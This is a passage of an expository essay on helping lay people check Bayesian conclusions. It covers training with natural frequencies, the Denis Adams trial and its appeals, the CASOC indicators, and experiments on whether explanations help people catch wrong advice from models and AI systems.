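Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer wrote a computer course that took less than two hours, and compared two ways of teaching. One taught people to pick the probabilities out of a problem and put them into Bayes' rule. The other taught them to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies, using a tree or a grid in which each square was one case. Both groups improved and could solve new kinds of problems. The second group improved more, and had kept more of what they had learned when tested again weeks later.

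One likely reason is that people cannot tell from a half-remembered formula that it is wrong, but they can redraw the missing parts of a tree if they know that the ill and the healthy must add up to everyone.

Later work suggests that the type of diagram matters too. In *How to Teach Bayesian Reasoning* (2025), Nicole Steib, Theresa Büchter and colleagues compared four courses with no course among 515 students of law or medicine. All four courses helped, and the best one combined natural frequencies with the double tree, the diagram whose lower half adds up everyone who tests positive. It was also the only course that worked equally well whatever the students' earlier marks in mathematics. This is encouraging because in some experiments counts alone have mainly helped people who were already good with numbers.

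These courses teach people to solve problems that include every number needed. A woman who had taken one could confirm her 7.5%, but she wouldn't learn from it whether the 1% base rate was right for her. She also couldn't draw a tree for Pathfinder, which has 14,000 probabilities.

### Leading questions

People may not need a whole course. In his thesis experiments, Dewitt asked people to write down their reasoning as they solved Bayesian problems, and found that most who succeeded followed the same steps. They divided everyone into those with and without the condition, and worked out how many in each group would test positive. Then they added up the positives and asked what share of them had the condition. Most of those who failed never divided people into the two groups.

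Dewitt then gave some people leading questions that took them through these steps, and more of them reached the right answer. Suggesting a definite number of people to imagine, so that they would work with counts, made no difference. Simply having to write down their reasoning helped too. A clinic could easily put such questions on a form:

1. Of 1,000 people like you, how many have the condition?
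2. How many of those test positive?
3. How many of the others test positive?
4. How many test positive altogether, and what share of them have the condition?

The first question is the most useful for a checker, because it makes her ask who is like her.

Dewitt's legal case suggests that people soon struggle with these calculations. One of 100 gang members had stamped on a man and left a size 12 footprint. One member in 20 wears that size, and so does the suspect. About five innocent members should also wear it, so the chance that the suspect left the print is about 1 in 6. Of 56 people, 46% said 1 in 5, which is close.

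Half of the 56 then learned that the forensic team wrongly reports a size 12 in 2% of tests on other sizes. This lowers the chance to about 1 in 10, because 95% of people wear other sizes, and errors on 2% of them make up more than a quarter of all reported size 12s. The other half learned that the team misses 1% of real size 12s, which shouldn't change the answer because the team did report a match. But both groups changed their estimates by the same amount, from an average of about 1 in 14 to 1 in 22. Many dismissed the error rate as too small to matter or adjusted their answer a little. Only three of the 28 people told about missed matches explained correctly why it made no difference.

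### Lay people who build their own networks

If the arithmetic is the obstacle, software can do it while people decide what goes into the model. Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested this with a program called BARD. Users list the variables that matter, join them with arrows and fill in the probability tables. They can then set a variable to a value and see how the other probabilities change.

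The researchers recruited 72 people through University College London, but some cancelled, leaving 59. Twenty-nine used BARD, after spending up to three and a half hours with its built-in texts and videos. The other 30 had up to an hour and a half of general training in reasoning with probabilities, then worked in blank Word documents. Everyone had two and a half hours for each of three problems, called "Black Site", "Cyber Attack" and "Kernel Error".

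The problems included most of the difficulties described in earlier sections. All three involved base rates, false positives and conflicting evidence. Two required explaining away, one included overlapping evidence, and one could prompt the zero-sum error of dismissing evidence that fits two rival explanations. Nine trained markers scored the written reports, two to each report.

| Average share of the available marks | With BARD | Without BARD |
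|---|---|---|
| Answers to the questions asked | 48% | 20% |
| All marks, including those for explanations | 48% | 32% |

That is a large improvement on problems that would be very hard to solve mentally. But people with BARD still earned less than half the marks. Their scores also varied more than the other group's, so some probably gained a lot and others very little.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the software from that of as much as two extra hours of training. The researchers also assigned people to groups by the dates they had signed up for, and the markers could see that the reports came in two formats. Cruz and colleagues call the result a proof of principle, which seems fair. Most participants had a degree and the best could win £250, whereas hospital patients have less time and a weaker incentive.

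Building a model is also a different skill from checking someone else's. A nurse who has built a small network knows that the base rates came from somewhere and that somebody chose to leave out each missing arrow. So when she sees the lung-cancer network, she may ask what else causes breathlessness. She could build her own version and compare the answers. If hers gave 15% and the hospital's gave 24%, she would still have to find out which was wrong. If the answers agreed, both networks might have left out bronchitis. Nobody in the BARD experiment had to look for a fault in a finished network, so the experiment doesn't show how often builders would find one.

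### The jury with calculators

The best-known attempt to lead lay people through a Bayesian calculation took place in an English criminal court, at the trial of Denis Adams for rape in January 1995. His DNA matched semen recovered from the victim, and he lived locally. The rest of the evidence favoured him. He didn't fit the victim's description of her attacker, she hadn't picked him out at an identity parade, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi that the prosecution did not challenge.

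The prosecution put the chance that an unrelated man's DNA would match at 1 in 200 million. The defence thought that 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, might be more accurate, and feared that any such figure would overwhelm evidence that had no number attached. So it called the statistician Peter Donnelly to show the jury how to weigh all the evidence on one scale. Donnelly recalls the case in *Appealing statistics* (2007).

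Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, give the figures that the court used as an illustration. The prior odds of guilt were 1 to 200,000, which roughly reflected the number of men in the area. The victim's failure to identify Adams had a probability of 10% if he was guilty and 90% if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The alibi had a probability of 25% if he was guilty and 50% if he was innocent, a ratio of 1/2. With the defence's DNA figure of 1 in 20 million, the calculation is

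1/200,000 × 20,000,000 × 1/9 × 1/2 = 5.6

The odds of guilt are therefore 5.6 to 1. The result depends heavily on which DNA figure the jury accepts.

| Chance of a coincidental DNA match | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

A juror who left out the base rate and started from even odds would get odds of guilt of more than a million to one with the middle figure. A juror who heard only the DNA evidence and committed the prosecutor's fallacy would think there was a 1 in 20 million chance that Adams was innocent. The calculation at least shows why the probability of guilt can be 85% even with such a rare match.

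The jury convicted him, but in April 1996 the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction, partly because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they didn't want to use Bayes' rule. At the retrial, the defence asked to explain the method again. This time the prosecution objected, but the judge allowed it, and the two sides worked together on a questionnaire. *Probable cause?* (Balding, 1997) reports that the questionnaire had blank spaces for jurors to enter their own probabilities, and that the court gave them calculators. One question was how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker. To get a likelihood ratio, jurors also needed the probability that she would say so if he wasn't.

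The second jury convicted him too, and in October 1997 the Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal. English juries deliberate in secret, so we don't know whether anyone filled in the form, which figures they chose, or whether they multiplied them correctly. We therefore can't tell from this case whether lay people can follow a guided calculation.

### Why the Court of Appeal refused

One of the court's reasons for rejecting the method was that a formula intrudes on the jury's task. In the court's view, jurors alone should weigh the evidence, using their common sense and knowledge of the world.

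Another objection was practical. The summary of the 1996 judgment in *Regina v Adams* quotes the court's argument that jurors who broadly agree about the strength of a piece of evidence may still choose different numbers for it. They could settle the difference only by taking an average, which would represent nobody's view. This is a serious problem. Suppose two jurors think the failed identification counts clearly in Adams's favour, but one writes a ratio of 1/5 and the other 1/20. With the defence's DNA figure and the same alibi ratio, the first gets odds of guilt of 10 to 1 (91%) and the second 2.5 to 1 (71%). One might convict and the other acquit because of a difference neither had noticed when they discussed the evidence.

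But each juror could do the calculation with her own numbers and then vote, so the jurors wouldn't have to average anything. They could see from the form where they disagreed and whether it mattered. If they accepted the prosecution's DNA figure, for example, their odds would be 100 to 1 and 25 to 1, which are both probabilities above 95%. Jurors who never write down a number may disagree just as much without knowing it.

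In the second appeal, the court called such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment" and thought jurors unlikely to understand the method fully, and even less likely to apply it accurately. The experiments mostly support that prediction. In the German experiment on odds and natural frequencies, almost nine in ten students answered wrongly when they had to combine just two test results using odds. The questionnaire and calculators would have helped jurors with the steps, but they would still have had to understand each question.

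The ruling barred experts, in cases without special features, from encouraging juries to put numbers on non-scientific evidence. A jury can still hear that the chance of a match is 1 in 20 million, and must then weigh that number against an alibi without any help. Adams's lawyers had already worried about this imbalance.

Statisticians have mainly replied that jurors still face the same difficulty if the method is rejected. Balding concedes that almost everyone, on first meeting the problem, expects formulas to do jurors more harm than good. But he says few of them can suggest another way to avoid the mistakes people make without guidance. He preferred that lawyers and expert witnesses learn the rules themselves and present evidence more carefully. Aitken and Taroni also want judges, lawyers and jurors to learn the basics. They prefer experts to report likelihood ratios, though they accept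 that jurors and lawyers have trouble understanding them.

### Questioning the inputs and leaving the arithmetic to software

Dewitt reports that Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, who work on Bayesian networks, argue instead that untrained people shouldn't have to do any of the calculation and that a court should give them the result from a Bayesian network program. Queen Mary University of London's *The fallacy of reasoning about evidence in Court* describes how jurors would answer the questions about the inputs and trust a Bayesian tool with the rest. An expert, such as a DNA specialist, would normally supply one of the answers.

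The proposal resembles Ward Edwards's idea that people should judge each piece of evidence and a machine should combine them. It also directs jurors' effort away from the arithmetic, where programs rarely go wrong. A juror in the Adams case could have asked why the experts' DNA figures differed by a factor of 100, and whether 200,000 was the right number of men. Both questions affect the answer more than whether the alibi is assigned 1/2 or 1/3.

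Lawyers can object that the jury must reach its own conclusion, and that a program's output would do this for it. Queen Mary University of London calls this objection irrational, because nobody forbids jurors who know Bayes' rule to use it. That dismissal seems too quick, because a juror who hears only that a computer has calculated an 85% probability of guilt may not be deciding for herself, as she would be if she chose every input and saw the result change.

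The division into inputs and arithmetic also leaves out the structure of the model. The Adams calculation treats the victim's description and the identity parade as one piece of evidence. If someone had entered them separately, with a ratio of 1/9 for each, the odds would have been about 0.6 to 1 instead of 5.6 to 1. A woman who has said that a man looks nothing like her attacker is unlikely to pick him out of a line, so most of that difference would come from double counting, even if every input were reasonable and every multiplication correct.

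The prosecutor in *People v Collins*, a Californian case, made a mistake of this kind. He multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard and a moustache as if they were independent, although men with beards often have moustaches. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968. A computer told to multiply the same numbers would have got the same result. Jurors who leave the arithmetic to software therefore need to question the arrows as well as the inputs, one of the things BARD's users had to learn.

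### Event trees against network diagrams

Fenton, Neil and their colleagues also recommend showing jurors the network, because an event tree, which has a branch for each way the facts could have come about, soon becomes crowded. Dewitt compared the two diagrams in an online experiment with 364 Americans. Participants read about a murder on an island of 1,000 people, where the killer had left size 10 footprints and a suspect wore that size. They then saw the probability that the suspect had left them, with an event tree, a network diagram, or only a statement that computer analysis had calculated it. Afterwards they saw a second version that allowed for forensic errors, which increased the tree's important branches from two to six but left the network with five boxes.

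Each time, they rated their trust in the result and their understanding of how it was calculated, both on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| | Trust, no errors | Trust, with errors | Understanding, no errors | Understanding, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Network diagram | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Statement only | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

Participants rated the tree higher on trust in the simple case, but rated the network higher on both measures when the case included errors. Dewitt found much the same pattern among people who were good with numbers and people who were bad with them, and recommends the network for legal cases.

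Some of the network's advantage may come from the design. Its first diagram included two boxes that had no purpose until the errors appeared. Dewitt suspects that these boxes made people distrust the network at first and trust it more once they saw what the boxes were for. The network also stays simple because its diagram leaves out the probability tables. The tree is harder to read partly because it shows more of what a checker would need.

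Participants did not have to answer questions about either diagram, and every result they saw was correct, so higher trust was always the better response. The ratings of understanding are also doubtful. In the simple case, people who had read only that a computer calculated the figure rated their understanding of the calculation at 4.7, slightly higher than people who had seen a diagram of it.

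## Testing whether readers can catch a wrong conclusion

To find out whether a diagram or an explanation helps people check a program, researchers have to show them some wrong conclusions. Most studies measure something easier, which readers can often do well on without checking anything.

| Measure | Typical question | How a reader can do well without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of clarity and trust | "How clear was this report?" | Like a well-written report that is wrong |
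| Comprehension questions | "What does the 7.5% refer to?" | Understand every figure but never ask whether the 1% base rate is right |
| Size of belief change | "How probable did you think it was before, and how probable is it now?" | Apply a likelihood ratio correctly when the ratio itself is wrong |
| Quality of decisions | "Would you order the follow-up test?" | Follow a program that is usually right |
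| Detection of planted errors | "Is this report correct?" | Reject every report |

The 2025 studies of network explanations used ratings and comprehension questions. The only direct test of whether readers can catch a wrong conclusion is to give them reports with planted errors. Some of the reports must be correct, so that a reader who rejects everything doesn't get full marks.

### What the CASOC indicators prove

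Researchers who study how jurors understand forensic evidence often use a list of five indicators that Kristy Martire and her colleagues developed. The list is called CASOC, after the indicators' initials.

| Indicator | What the person has to do | What passing proves |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Give equally strong evidence equal weight | The way the expert expressed the evidence didn't change her answer |
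| Sensitivity | Give stronger evidence more weight | She can tell stronger evidence from weaker |
| Coherence | Respond logically, without errors such as inversion | She avoided the particular errors that the researchers looked for |
| Ability | Use what the expert told her to solve a new problem | She can apply the principle as well as repeat it |
| Orthodoxy | Change her belief as Bayes' rule requires | She gave the evidence its stated strength |

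Some of these are easy to pass. A juror who ignores all forensic evidence is consistent. One who doubles her odds for a likelihood ratio of 100 and triples them for a ratio of 1 million is sensitive, though both increases are far too small. Orthodoxy is much harder, but jurors pass by believing the figures they are given. If a laboratory prints a ratio of 800 when it should have printed 8, a juror who suspects a misprint and ignores the figure fails because she didn't multiply her odds by 800.

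Of the indicators, ability comes closest to what a checker needs. Someone who has seen how a 1% base rate leads to 7.5% could show this ability by working out the result for a 10% base rate. Ability also has the least evidence. In the review by Morrison and colleagues, two reviewers thought that three studies had tested it, but Geoffrey Morrison doubted that they had.

In a few studies of forensic evidence, researchers deliberately showed people an error. Participants in one study judged whether a written statement containing the prosecutor's fallacy was correct. Between 74 and 93% failed to reject it, depending on how they had received the evidence earlier. In another study, which used statements from real cases, forensic-medicine students accepted the fallacy 69% of the time, forensic-science students 32% and criminal-justice professionals 15%.

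Most of these rates are far higher than the 2 to 17% of people who seemed to commit the fallacy when they gave their own estimates. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants agreed with a statement because its wording resembled what they had just read. If they are right, the results are poor evidence about how people reason. The results still matter to anyone who relies on readers to catch errors, since a patient who accepts a wrong sentence because it looks familiar has still missed the mistake.

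### When the program is sometimes wrong

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people correct a program's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 Americans estimated apartment prices, usually with the help of a simple formula. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw the formula itself, which in its shortest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It therefore greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and anyone looking at the formula could have worked out why.

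In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who saw only the prediction. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. The short formula made the program's predictions easier to guess, but people didn't follow them more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate.

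The first experiment also shows why ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. People were more confident in the short, visible formula than in a hidden one with eight inputs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were equally close to the predictions of both.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* found a related problem in 2020. People judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They saw a program's answer and its stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people who saw explanations weren't significantly more accurate than those who saw only the answer and confidence. With beer reviews, for example, people were right 88% of the time with an explanation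 and 89% without one.

Newer experiments with language models give similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. The 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are useful to lay readers, who can spot them without knowing the subject.

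In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) looked in more detail at how the effects differed when the advice was right and when it was wrong. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Participants received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which matched the judgment of three car experts 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice. Others also saw explanations, the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

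| What participants saw | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Difference (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 43.8% | 32.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts too | 36.4% | 27.9% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Explanation too | 40.0% | 28.1% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The difference between the two rejection rates measures how well people told wrong advice from correct advice. It would be 0 for someone who accepted everything or rejected everything. The difference hardly changed with the amount of information people had, although those with the most decided correctly 5 percentage points more often than those with the least. They did better because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 75% of the time without catching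 any errors.

Seeing the two separate verdicts changed participants' decisions only when the verdicts agreed. Participants then followed the advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement made the advice no more likely to be right. This was reasonable, since in ordinary life agreement is often evidence that advice is right. It is more worrying that conflicting verdicts didn't change their decisions, because a conflict is an obvious reason to look at the car again.

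### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Someone who checks a program is judging its reasoning, which is hard to do fairly after learning the outcome. In *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues (2019) asked 98 American students to assess a fictional doctor who had to say whether a woman was carrying one baby or twins.

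In these cases, 90 or 95% of pregnancies were single, and the doctor's test was right 70 or 75% of the time. One baby was therefore always the better diagnosis, even when the test indicated twins. With a 5% base rate of twins and a test that is right 70% of the time, a "twins" result raises the probability of twins to only 11%. The students were also told whether the woman was carrying one baby or twins, which the doctor couldn't have known. They then said whether the doctor had drawn the most reasonable conclusion.

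| Doctor's diagnosis | Called reasonable when it was right | Called reasonable when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One baby (more probable) | about 67% | about 54% |
| Twins (less probable) | about 59% | about 39% |

The students took some account of the probabilities, but the outcome influenced them more. They even approved of a lucky diagnosis of twins slightly more often than an unlucky diagnosis of one baby.

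A second experiment, with 141 people online, found the same two influences. Participants paid more attention to the probabilities when they saw a picture of the counts than when they read counts or percentages. However, only 75 of the 141 passed all four attention checks.

People can also be unfair before they know the outcome. Psychologists have found that people judge an argument to be less logical when they don't believe its conclusion, an effect called belief bias. A nurse who is convinced that a patient has cancer may find fault with sound reasoning that leads to 2.8%. And if the woman at the clinic turns out to be ill, people reviewing her case may unfairly blame the program for giving 7.5%. Anyone who tests readers on old cases should hide how the cases ended.

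### A test that a clinic could run

The clinic could test its readers with four versions of the woman's report. One gives the correct 7.5%. Another uses a base rate of 10% instead of 1% and gives 47%. A third inverts the conditional probability and gives her an 80% chance of being ill. In the fourth, somebody has entered the same positive result twice and the program counts the copies as independent, which gives 39%.

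All three wrong figures are too high, so a reader could get full marks by rejecting anything above 10%. The clinic can prevent this by adding cases in which the same figures are right.

| Reported probability | Wrong for | Right for |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | A woman from a group in which 10% are ill | A woman who came for routine screening |
| 47% | A woman who came for routine screening | A woman from a group in which 10% are ill |
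| 80% | A woman who came for routine screening | A specialist's patient, from a group in which a third are ill |
| 39% | A screened woman whose one positive result appears twice | A screened woman with positive results from two independent tests |

To find the errors, readers need to know which group the woman belongs to, how common the condition is in that group, how accurate the test is, and which sample each result came from. A few people who know Bayes' rule should look for the errors first, because if they can't find one, a patient's failure to find it proves nothing about the patient's ability to check conclusions.

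Each case should have different names, a different disease and slightly different figures, because a reader who saw two versions of the same case could find the error by comparing them. The clinic should also ask readers who reject a report what is wrong with it, since someone may reject the 47% because she distrusts computers, without having noticed the wrong base rate.

The clinic then assigns readers at random to groups. One group gets only the number, and other groups each get the number with one addition the clinic wants to test. A further group could get the facts without a conclusion and make its own estimates, which would show whether a wrong number from the program leaves people worse off than no number.

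The score is the percentage of wrong reports that readers reject minus the percentage of correct reports that they reject. Suppose each group has 50 readers, and each reader sees four wrong reports and four correct ones. The results might look like this.

| Group | Wrong reports rejected | Correct reports rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 15 |
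| With an explanation | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 15 |
| With a warning that reports may be wrong | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 15 |
| With a list of questions to ask | 120 of 200 (60%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 35 |

In this invented example, only the list of questions made readers better at telling wrong reports from correct ones. The explanation made them more trusting, and the warning made them more suspicious. A clinic that counted only the errors caught would have thought the warning just as good as the list. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a 5-point difference in the score but is unlikely to produce a 20-point difference.

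Half the reports in the test are wrong, a much higher rate than would be acceptable in a real program. Suppose that in practice 40 of every 1,000 reports are wrong. Readers with the list of questions would reject 24 of those 40, but also 240 of the 960 correct ones, so only 1 in 11 of the reports they rejected would be wrong. A reader's objection is evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4 (60% over 25%). That is enough to justify having someone look at the report again, but not throwing it away.

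If the clinic also wants to measure changes in belief, it should ask the same readers for their odds before and after they see the evidence, as Morrison and colleagues recommend. The case should start with odds far from even. A court that adapts the test for jurors should also try it on groups, because jurors decide together and all the studies in the forensic review tested people one at a time.

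### Devices that make people look harder

*Show me the evidence*, a 2026 study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides the remedies for relying too much on AI into those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Explanations are usually meant to do the second, but in these experiments they mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI.

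Asking users for their own estimate first is one way to make them consider the evidence. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price all 12 apartments before mentioning the program. When these people later saw its predictions and could revise their prices, those who also saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. This is only indirect evidence for the method, because everyone in the experiment made an estimate first, and the earlier experiments used for comparison also differed in other ways. Radiologists who formed an opinion before they saw altered AI advice were hardly better protected against it than those who saw the advice first.

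Making an estimate also takes time, and a user who becomes attached to it may reject good advice. The clinic's test could record how long readers take and how many correct reports they reject. Mishra and colleagues mention earlier research that found such methods, known as cognitive forcing, reduce overreliance but demand more effort. In their own experiment, everyone had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and the best-performing group still accepted almost two-thirds of the wrong advice.

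A specific warning can direct people's attention to a likely error. In the fourth apartment experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates were further from the program's inflated prices than those of participants who saw no message, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. But the message appeared only on the two apartments that the program had overpriced, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the warning would make people reject a correct price.

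A Bayesian network could produce a similar warning automatically, because it can calculate how rare a patient's combination of findings is. It might print "fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients should have these findings together". Such a result would suggest a typing error, a disease missing from the network or a very unusual patient, and the user could find out which.

Designers can also show the case against the program's answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested a program that judged reviews and highlighted the words supporting its verdict. When it was less confident, it also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite verdict. People agreed with these less confident verdicts less often than when they saw only the supporting words, but their overall accuracy was no better than with the confidence figure alone. One likely reason is that 18 of the 25 less confident verdicts on each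 type of review were correct, so people were mostly given reasons to doubt correct answers.
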